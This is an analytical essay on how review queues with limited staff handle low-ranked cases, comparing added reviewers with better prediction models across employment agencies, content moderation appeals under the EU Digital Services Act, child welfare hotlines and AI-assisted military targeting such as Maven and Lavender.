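The German records include how long everyone stayed unemployed. A platform would need a random sample of its unread reports before it could do the same calculation.

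### What a point costs

A point of capacity and a point of R² are different things, so the ratio isn't enough to choose between them without the cost of each. Adding staff is the better choice if a point of capacity costs less than the ratio times the cost of a point of R².

Equal steps can also mislead when capacity is scarce. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio grows very large as capacity shrinks. If the agency above could interview only 1% of jobseekers, the ratio would be about 56 instead of 2.7, but adding one point of capacity would mean doubling its staff. At Facebook, one point would mean 600 million reviews a month, around ten times what its reviewers were doing in late 2021. Proportional steps give a steadier comparison. In the example, 10% more interviews find a little over twice as many extra people as a 10% increase in R², whether the agency starts by interviewing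 1% or 20% of jobseekers.

The same thing happens in Perdomo (2023), *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which introduced the ratio. That paper measures the total benefit of an intervention, such as tutoring, instead of the share of needy people found. When outcomes follow a bell curve and capacity α is below 5%, the ratio is roughly γ/α, where γ, the square root of R², measures accuracy. With γ at 0.4 and room for 2% of people, the ratio is about 20, so expanding the programme gives more benefit for the money unless a percentage point of capacity costs 20 times as much as a 0.01 increase in γ. The ratio is large mostly because α is small. In this model, increasing either capacity or γ by 10% of its current value adds about the same benefit, unless the average person also gains a lot from the intervention.

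Staff costs rise with the number of cases, but the cost of building a model mostly doesn't. Suppose a review costs $40 and an agency handles 10,000 cases a month. A point of capacity means 100 more reviews, which cost $4,000 a month. At a ratio of 2.7, a point of accuracy is the better buy only if it costs less than about $1,500 a month, which is too little to pay one data scientist. With 10 million cases, that threshold rises to about $1.5 million a month. The view that the budget is the real decision therefore fits a county hotline or a small bank better than a very large platform.

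New reviewers also have to be as good as the present ones. If all reviewers miss the same proportion of what they read, the gains from more reviewers and from a better model shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. If the new reviewers are much worse, as some of Coinbase's contractors were, adding reviewers loses its advantage.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of both options for a hypothetical cash transfer programme in Ethiopia, using a survey of 4,694 households, about a third of them below the poverty line. Better prediction here means surveying more households, at $13 each, because the programme can't rank a household it has no data on. Greater capacity means paying $100 to more households, which costs about eight times as much per household. Starting with survey data on 20% of households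 and money to pay 5%, adding a percentage point of capacity reached far more poor households than surveying another 1%, but its higher cost cancelled the advantage. The best plan was to expand both together.

The researchers then changed the measure of success from the number of poor households reached to one that gives each dollar more weight the poorer its recipient is. Under this measure, the programme should spend much of its early budget on surveys. A platform with a review queue faces the same choice of measure. Additional reviewers are more valuable to a platform that counts every harmful post equally than to one that mainly wants to reach the few credible death threats, for which the order of the queue matters more.

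The 2026 paper also studies German jobseekers again, with records up to 2021. Most of the benefit of prediction came from information about a person's past dealings with the employment agency. Under illustrative costs, the agency should acquire the most useful records first and then spend on capacity.

### The case for spending on the model

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), economists who study algorithms in government, take a much more favourable view of prediction. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, they argue that officials often rank cases badly and that software can correct the ranking at little extra cost per case. Their main example is a tool that advises New York City judges on whom to release before trial. They round its cost up to $4 million from the $2.7 million given in news reports, and estimate that it leads to 1,000 fewer jail stays a year, each saving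 $34,500, for a total of $34.5 million.

The savings are a projection, made while a formal evaluation was still under way. The estimate assumes that judges achieve a quarter of what the algorithm could achieve alone. Ludwig also runs the research centre that helped the city build the tool. But the tool would still pay for itself even if the estimate were several times too high. Ludwig and colleagues concede that a small suburb that had to build its own tool might not recover the cost.

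Workplace inspections come closer to a ranked queue. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only some of the sites with high injury rates. Because OSHA chose some of them at random, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) could measure the effect of inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They found that an average inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and they estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the sites. To match that by hiring more inspectors, OSHA would have had to double its inspections, with the extra ones working as well as the rest.

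Nearly all of this gain came from a simple ranking, and machine learning added little to it. According to a passage from the study quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), sending the same number of inspectors to the sites with the most past injuries would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries. Ludwig and colleagues mention a similar result for police misconduct, where an algorithm did only modestly better than a count of an officer's past incidents.

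These findings are mostly consistent with the first-mile result. New York and OSHA were replacing weak rankings, and a decent ranking helps a great deal when an organisation lacks one. Meta and the large banks already have models, so the relevant comparison for them is between a good model and a slightly better one.

Making predictions more accurate can take time as well as money. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency that learns more about each person every month, while some of the people it wants to help drop out, for instance because a landlord evicts them. Suppose 50 tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction every month. After two months only about 12 are still in their homes, so 20 housing vouchers can prevent at most about 12 evictions, however good the predictions have become. The paper also shows that the ranking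 itself can get worse, because the people at highest risk are the easiest to identify and leave first. Waiting helped in the earlier example of newly posted videos because a single period showed which ones would spread. Waiting would be a poor policy for reviewing a payment if a thief could withdraw the money within the hour.

### When a needless review does harm

*V* counts only the people in need whom staff reach, not the people they review unnecessarily. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say they chose this definition for services where a false alarm does no harm. Offering someone job training unnecessarily wastes some money, but an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, and a frozen account can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

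In the worked example, the next 100 interviews reach 31 people in need and 69 who aren't. With the extra point of accuracy, the agency reaches 11 more people in need and spares 11 others a needless interview, because the number of interviews stays the same. If each needless interview does a quarter as much harm as each successful one does good, the two options are equally good. If it does more harm than that, accuracy is the better choice. Once the harm exceeds about 45% of the benefit, the extra interviews do more harm than good, and the agency shouldn't add them even if they are free.

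Perdomo limits the earlier results in the same way, to interventions that help most of the people who receive them, and gives invasive medical examinations as an exception. Whether a review queue meets this condition depends on what the review involves. A moderator can read a harmless post, or an investigator can close a false alert, without hurting anyone else, although the reviewer may suffer from the work. The case for adding reviewers rather than improving the model is therefore fairly safe for platforms and for the first look at a bank alert, but much weaker for child welfare, where the scarce resource is a visit to the family's home.

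### Reviewing somewhere other than the top

Both options so far assume that reviewers start with the highest scores. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption for programmes that can also act on a score alone. Even a perfect risk score leaves some uncertainty. If ten households each have a 60% chance of being poor, no model using the same information can identify which ones are. A visit can show whether a household is poor, and the paper proves that visits do the most good around the point where the money would run out if the programme relied on scores alone. Households far above that point should get aid without a visit, and those far below it should get neither.

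The chance of being poor above which a household should get aid without a visit depends only on the cost of a visit relative to the value of the aid. If a visit costs $20 and the aid is worth $100, the programme should visit only households with less than an 80% chance of being poor. At 80%, giving the aid without a visit wastes $20 on average, the same as the cost of the visit.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on landmine clearance in a Colombian municipality where about 10% of areas were contaminated. With enough teams to clear 10% of the areas, their best model alone sent 39% of the teams to areas with mines. Checking another well-chosen 10% of areas beforehand raised that share to 70%. With a weaker model, random checks raised it only from 35% to 39%. Well-chosen checks therefore added 31 percentage points, compared with a 4-point difference between the two models alone.

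Platforms already do something similar when software removes the worst-scoring posts and people review the doubtful ones. This works only to the extent that platforms can tolerate mistakes among the posts nobody reviews. By the same reasoning, if a bank put the harm of wrongly freezing an account at $1,000 and the cost of a review at $20, it would need to be 98% sure before freezing an account without a review. Few scores are that reliable, so its investigators would still need to start near the top of the queue.

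## Whether appeals and reserved reviews give low-ranked cases a way in

Starting at the top of the queue would matter less if low-ranked cases could reach a person in some other way. Defenders of ranking say they can, because users can appeal and organisations can reserve reviews for cases the model may have misjudged. Both use staff time. If the platform in the earlier example moves 10 of its 100 daily reviews to another purpose, its staff stop at rank 90 and miss the one or two harmful posts at ranks 91 to 100. The move is justified only if staff find at least that many harmful posts with those ten reviews, or if the reviews have some other benefit.

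### Ten reviews at random

Reviewing a random sample of unread reports, which the platform might already do to measure what it misses, does little for any particular case. Ten such reviews a day would catch one harmful post every four or five days, and a harmful post at rank 400 would have roughly a 1% chance of being reviewed. But nobody has to apply, so the sampling also covers reports from people who don't know theirs went unread.

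The platform could improve the odds by reserving the reviews for a part of the queue where it knows the model is weak. If 50 of the unread reports are in a language the model handles badly, and 5 of those concern harmful posts, ten reviews there would give each report a one in five chance of being reviewed and find about one harmful post a day. But the platform must already have sampled its unread reports to know where the model is weak.

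### What EU law requires of appeals

An appeal gives the platform information the model lacked, which is that someone who has seen the post thinks the outcome was wrong. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest platforms to run a free complaint system and to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain when a platform removes their post or refuses to act on their report, so Article 20 protects people who report posts much more clearly than Article 22 of the GDPR does. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone.

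In the UK riots cases, software rejected users' reports and then their appeals. The DSA does not apply in Britain, but even in the EU a company could argue that its staff "supervise" decisions without reading each complaint. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that Meta has promised the European Commission that it will improve appeals on Facebook and Instagram. Within four months, Meta must give users a text box to explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored wants Meta to explain who will examine those files and how much of the work software will do.

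Human reviewers could feasibly read every appeal, but not every post. Users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years, or some 226,000 a day, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At 130 reviews per person per day, the pace implied by Facebook's figures, about 1,700 reviewers on duty each day could read all the appeals from every platform in the EU.

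Platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, according to the Commission. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard uses platforms' own reports to calculate a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, counting only the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Appeals evidently correct many mistakes, but the Commission presents its figure as a success for users whose own posts or accounts a platform had restricted.

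People who want a platform to take down someone else's post seem to do much worse. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament member's question to the Commission, Arimont (2026) cites tests by the campaign group HateAid in which 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025. After HateAid had used every available remedy, platforms had removed just 57% of the illegal content it reported.

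### A second opinion from outside the platform

A low success rate could mean that most complaints are weak or that platforms reject good ones. Independent reviewers can help determine which. Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, and the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* confirms that this includes users whose reports the platform chose not to act on. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies. All are free to the user, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

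Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them within the Centre's remit. When its staff examined posts that platforms had left up, they disagreed with the platform 63% of the time. If the example platform's appeals were as well founded, ten reviews would find about six harmful posts, several times as many as ranks 91 to 100 contain. The platform's appeals would probably be weaker, because most users give up before reaching the Centre and those who persist tend to have strong cases. Organisations that monitor hate speech also bring many of the disputes, and three of them submitted more than 1,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*.

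Even an outside appeal can end without anyone reading the post. In 72% of its decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. Most of these disputes were about suspended accounts. When a post is still online, the Centre can open the link itself, but about a third of disputes over such posts also ended in default. The Centre takes 65 days on average to decide, while one of the riot posts that the Oversight Board examined went up six days before the gathering it advertised. The Centre's decisions do not bind the platform, and it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out.

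Free appeals can also overload the people who hear them. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which the prospect of an outside appeal made platforms' decisions more accurate. Complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the platform had to accept the outcome. The DSA allows only a nominal fee, and because users can choose which body hears their appeal, competition has pushed the fee to zero. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of platforms on this system, argue that it now encourages quantity over quality. A fee would discourage weak complaints, but it would also discourage people from reporting threats against others.

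People can appeal only decisions they know about. Under the DSA, a platform that removes a post must give its author reasons, and one that receives a report of illegal content must tell the person who sent it what it decided. The duty to answer reports doesn't cover those that say a post breaks the platform's own rules, which were the basis for 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. Someone who is threatened in a post but never sees it hears nothing. Even users who do get a decision may not learn about the outside dispute settlement bodies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists how platforms inform users about these bodies as one of five problem areas.

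### A second queue with its own cutoff

Meta also looks for its own mistakes through its High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) channel, a queue of removed posts that may have been harmless. Software gives each post a priority score based on how sensitive the topic is, how likely a mistake is, how many views the post might get and who posted it. But reviewers examine these posts only "where capacity allows", so low-ranked posts in this queue can also go unreviewed.

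The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) concerns a post that ranked too low to get another review. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban had announced the reopening of schools for girls. A reviewer removed the post as praise for a terrorist organisation, and another reviewer rejected the newspaper's appeal. Both decisions were wrong, because Meta's rules allow news reports about such groups. The post then entered the HIPO queue, but fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, and they also had to cover others. Other posts had higher scores, and nobody opened this one. Meta restored it only after the Board selected the case.

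The newspaper claims more than a million readers a day, but the post had only about 300 views, which probably lowered its score. The Board told Meta to re-examine how it ranks these cases and to assign more reviewers in every language. Meta (2023) later reported that it had run tests in ten languages and introduced tools to increase HIPO's review capacity. More capacity would let reviewers get further down the list, but there would still be a cutoff.

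Reviewing removals a second time can be a good use of scarce reviews. Suppose the example platform's reviewers catch 27 harmful posts a day but also wrongly remove 7 of the 70 harmless ones they read. If ten more reviews of the most doubtful of those 34 removals restored 4 harmless posts, many managers would accept missing one or two harmful ones in exchange. But HIPO deals only with removals, so it can't help a user whose report nobody read, and that user can't submit a case to it.

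### Extra review for accounts on a list

Meta's cross-check programme is meant to prevent wrongful removals. One part applies to any user's posts, and another protects a list of accounts that includes some news outlets. If Meta finds that a listed account's post breaks the rules, the post stays up until two more teams have agreed. The Urdu newspaper's page once had cross-check protection, but it was not on the list when reviewers removed its post.

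The Oversight Board objected to how Meta chose accounts for cross-check. It wanted Meta to make its criteria public and put people whose speech matters for human rights ahead of its business partners. TipRanks' *Meta’s Oversight Board urges increased transparency around cross-check* quotes the Board as saying that these users should have a separate workflow so they don't compete with business partners "for limited resources".

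Meta agreed to separate the two groups where possible, but said the line between them is not always clear. Its legal and partnerships teams decided who qualified for three of the list's six categories. Meta refused to let users apply, saying that people would try to exploit the system and that good applications would be lost among weak ones. It offered instead to explore letting civil society groups nominate accounts. It also refused to disclose who was on the list. A local journalist therefore can't apply for this protection or find out from Meta whether they have it.

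The protection can expose users to more harm. If the example platform gave two extra reviews to each of ten listed posts a day, its staff would stop at rank 80 and miss about three harmful posts. Any listed post that did break the rules would also stay up longer, leaving whoever it attacked worse off than if an ordinary user had posted it.

### Cases that staff must examine

A rule can also require staff to examine every case of a certain kind, whatever its score. In Pennsylvania, for example, a county must immediately investigate any abuse allegation that meets the state's criteria, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The county's hotline received 15,768 referrals in 2017. Of these, 11,751 were less serious referrals that staff may dismiss, so the rule presumably covered the remaining quarter or so.

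Guaranteed investigation is the best route for people who cannot speak up for themselves. A child doesn't have to appeal, or even know that anyone has called. But somebody has to call, and the screener has to recognise that the allegation meets the criteria. The hotline has enough staff to check this for every call. A referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. Even at an hour each, a year's referrals amount to full-time work for about nine people, and the county had 34 screeners and supervisors. Investigations take much longer, and the guaranteed ones take priority.

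On the example platform, a guarantee would leave far more harmful posts unreviewed. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 daily reports are about threats, and 20 of those already rank in the top 100. Guaranteeing a review for all 60 adds 40 from below the cutoff, perhaps one of which concerns a harmful post. To make room, staff have to skip 40 other reports from the lower half of the top 100, about 8 of which concern harmful posts. The platform might still choose this if a credible death threat matters more than eight insults. But on the busy day there would be 120 threat reports and time for only 100 reviews, so the platform could not keep its promise without hiring. Users would also soon learn to label any report they cared about as a threat.

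### Priority that rises with waiting

Some queues raise a case's priority the longer it waits. One of the formulas that Facebook's engineers tested does this. It seems to guarantee that every case will eventually be reviewed. If a report's score rises by 0.01 for each hour in the queue, a report that starts at 0.30 would reach 0.70, the cutoff on an ordinary day, after 40 hours, before the platform closes it at 48 hours.

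But every other report gains priority at the same rate, and the staff can still read only a tenth of them. The score needed for a review therefore rises until only a tenth of reports reach it before they close. If the workload stays constant, the required score settles at 1.18, which is 0.70 plus the 0.48 that a report can gain in 48 hours. Staff still review the same reports, those that scored at least 0.70 on arrival, but now all of them have to wait. A report that scores 0.90 on arrival waits 28 hours instead of going almost straight to a reviewer.

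If the platform never closed reports, each one would eventually be reviewed, but the waits would keep growing. After 100 days, the platform would have received 100,000 reports and reviewed 10,000, and its staff would be reading reports from around day 10. A waiting rule requires nothing from the person who sent the report, but it is useful only where staff can keep up with the work over time and low-ranked cases would otherwise wait through one busy spell after another.

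### Making the limit an open rule

An institution can also limit the cases it admits to the number its staff can examine. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI makes it easy to submit more. Review is adequate only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only 2.6 years.

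Naito proposes measuring each submission's workload by features that anyone can count, such as a patent application's pages and claims, and capping the total admitted for review. Submissions beyond the cap could still get in after a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the scheme gained a median of three more years than adding review capacity alone. That advantage disappeared in most of the simulations if the scheme's effect on workload faded within about six years.

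The scheme deliberately ignores what a submission says. A platform that did the same in content moderation would lose the benefit of its ranking. It could instead keep the ranking and be open about the limit by telling users when it had closed their reports without anyone reading them. Sending that message would take no reviewer time, and users who now hear nothing could decide whether to appeal, report the post again or go to the police. However, the resulting appeals would take reviewer time, and a person attacked in the post who hadn't reported it would still not know that the report had gone unread.

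## Whether the same effect arises in lists of military targets

Armed forces also use software that finds and prioritizes more cases than their staff can examine, but their default outcome is the opposite of a platform's. A reported post stays up if nobody reviews it, whereas an army normally doesn't strike a target until someone has approved it. When reviewers run out of time, the army misses some enemy fighters and vehicles, but people below the cutoff are safer, including any civilians the software has mistaken for fighters.

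A shortage of analysts used to have this effect on a large scale. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

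Software can take away the protection of being overlooked. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Software from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance, detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, he was safe only as long as nobody noticed the vehicle. But an overlooked vehicle may also carry gunmen who threaten the soldiers on a raid, so commanders have good reason to want software that misses less.

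### Lowering the threshold to find more targets

Suppose an army can carry out 100 strikes a day, and software scores people by how likely they are to be fighters. With a threshold of 0.9, the software nominates 40 people, 4 of whom are civilians. The army has aircraft for 60 more strikes, so commanders lower the threshold to 0.7, which adds 60 people, 20 of them civilians. The number of strikes rises two and a half times, but the number of civilians on the list rises sixfold, from 4 to 24. Someone who scored 0.75 is now on the list, although nothing about that person has changed since the day before. Spare capacity therefore puts people in danger who would otherwise have been left alone, whereas on a platform it means more harmful posts are found.

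Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar effect in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six of them, all unnamed. They said that a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham reports that the total depended on where the army set the threshold, and that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it had too few targets.

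The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The account of the threshold and how it changed therefore depends on unnamed officers, whose testimony conflicts with the army's denial.

A high threshold also gives little protection if the scores are wrong. According to Air Force Times, a US Air Force general said that one of the service's targeting programs reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions. He blamed its training data.

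### Less time for each target

An army can also keep the whole list and shorten the review. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind a nomination. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At half an hour each, the same officers would need 231 working days. With the short check, everyone on the list is nominally reviewed, so there is no backlog or visible cutoff. But the check can't detect that a man on the list is a civilian, which is the most important error to catch on a list of suspected fighters.

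In a 2021 book published under a pen name, an officer whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, called for a machine to resolve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

More of the evidence about the US system comes from named officials. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, puts detections from drones and satellites on one screen, where staff can confirm a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that 20 people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used it to match or exceed a targeting team of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS traces the comparison to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The comparison measures output and doesn't establish how many of the targets were correct.

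Fewer staff need not mean hastier judgements, because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before the project people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that held for the 2003 team, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people who replaced them could then give each target at most a third of the former attention, even if the software did all the collecting. This estimate is rough because Cukor was recalling approximate percentages, but the reduction in attention is far smaller than the reduction in staff.

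According to a study of the 18th Airborne Corps quoted by C4ISRNET, the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If twenty people shared that work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, though not every tactical decision is a strike.

Output in real wars has risen quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that in 2022 the corps passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. One officer described agreeing with the software's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." By Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026), the system could later process about 1,000 targets a day, and about 5,000 once it included large language models. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours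 of its war with Iran in February 2026. In October the Marine Corps made the system available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Manson says that the ability to cross-check targets is eroding at this speed, while CSIS says that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Neither gives the number of people who reviewed the targets in Iran or the time they spent on each, and those figures would settle the disagreement.

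### When the check for civilians runs short

Target lists also contain places that analysts approved years ago, which stay on the list until somebody removes them. Leaving an old entry unreviewed is therefore dangerous, much as it is with a reported post.

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites unnamed sources who said senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New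 Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time.

Analysts had more entries to recheck than they could manage, and the default was reversed, so entries that nobody rechecked remained targets. Limited capacity doesn't explain everything, though. Kaine (2026), a US senator's letter to the defense secretary, cites reports that an analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019 and that the military kept revalidating it anyway. The official findings might show which failure mattered more, but in October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

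The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who specialise in protecting civilians. These teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, drew up "no strike" lists and identified areas with many civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence's *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026) shows that the centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and then lost roughly two-thirds of them. At Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, a team of ten fell to one before the military restored "a handful" of posts, according to ProPublica. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on how well the department had carried out its plan to reduce civilian harm. Just Security summarizes the report as finding that the cuts had left the department in violation of its own policy and federal law.

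If five advisers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and spent half an hour on each, they would need 100 hours apiece, or two and a half working weeks. With less time, they would have to choose which strikes to check, and the others could go ahead without their review. Other staff and military lawyers also review targets, so someone else may still examine a strike that the advisers miss. The number of Iranian targets the advisers saw is unknown. If whoever limits the staff makes the decision, the officials who cut these teams share responsibility for any mistake the teams would have caught.

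More strikes can also kill more civilians even if each check is as good as before. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites counts of alleged US strikes in Somalia from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. In the two years before Maven's software arrived there in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

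Those figures are weak evidence against the software. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules for strikes applied. Kraus recounts that the special operations troops who first received the software found it useless and disconnected it, although they later found some use for it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't separate the software's effect from that of the new rules.

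### Who controls how the list is made

Commanders argue that armies prioritized targets long before they had software, and that an officer still makes the final decision and is accountable for it. The school strike in Minab supports the first claim. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades, under the scrutiny of military lawyers. Its sources add that people also review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI put the school on the list.

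Defenders of the technology also say it could prevent such mistakes. A member of the Maven team blamed delays in adopting AI for the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. One of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the Minab school, but its findings never reached the target database. Software that compared every old entry with recent images could do the rechecking that analysts had no time for. This is the best military argument that machine reviewers can remove a cutoff. But somebody has to act on the warnings, and in the Minab case commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they had.

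The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has long argued that people must keep control and judgement over decisions that put lives at risk, including decisions that software only supports. For a target list, this means people must control what data the software uses, where the threshold lies and how old an entry may be, as well as the final approval. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) bases a similar argument on the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. It describes the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to meet that duty and calls for the United States to examine whether AI played a part.

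The commanders' argument shows who is accountable for a strike, but an officer can be accountable for a target that nobody has properly examined. At Minab, the decisive mistake was in an entry made years before the final approval. The broader idea of control fits that case better, and it applies equally to lists that people compile by hand.

### What armies could measure

An army could run below-threshold tests without striking anyone. Analysts would take a random sample of people who scored just under the threshold, spend as long as necessary on each and count the civilians. Commanders would then know roughly how many civilians a lower threshold would add to the list. Abraham reports that the Israeli army did a similar check above the threshold. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct, and the army then approved wide use of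 the list. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. The rate would probably be higher among people just below the threshold, because the evidence against them is weaker.

Override rates would also be useful, particularly if staff reject a smaller share of targets on days with 1,000 nominations than on days with 70. A low rate alone could mean either a good list or hurried reviewers. Military exercises could distinguish the two, because the organisers know the right answers. They could label a school as a barracks and see how many teams notice at different workloads. A software fault created a similar test in Allegheny County when it gave hotline workers the wrong scores. Armies could also count the entries overdue for rechecking, as bank examiners count unread alerts.

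Recall at capacity is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of an enemy's fighters to compare with the targets found. Outcomes are also harder to establish than in a bank, where customers report fraud, or in the Colorado trial, where researchers had hospital records. The army that carried out a strike often decides who the dead were, and it may not investigate closely. By early July, more than four months after the Minab strike, commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that Cohen's sources said would almost always follow at once. Appeals provide no data either, because people on a target list don't know they are on it.

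The formula for comparing staff with accuracy assumes that a needless review does no harm, so it could apply to only part of the process. The assumption is reasonable when reviewers check for civilians, although a delay may let a fighter escape. It fails for strikes, where a false alarm can kill someone.
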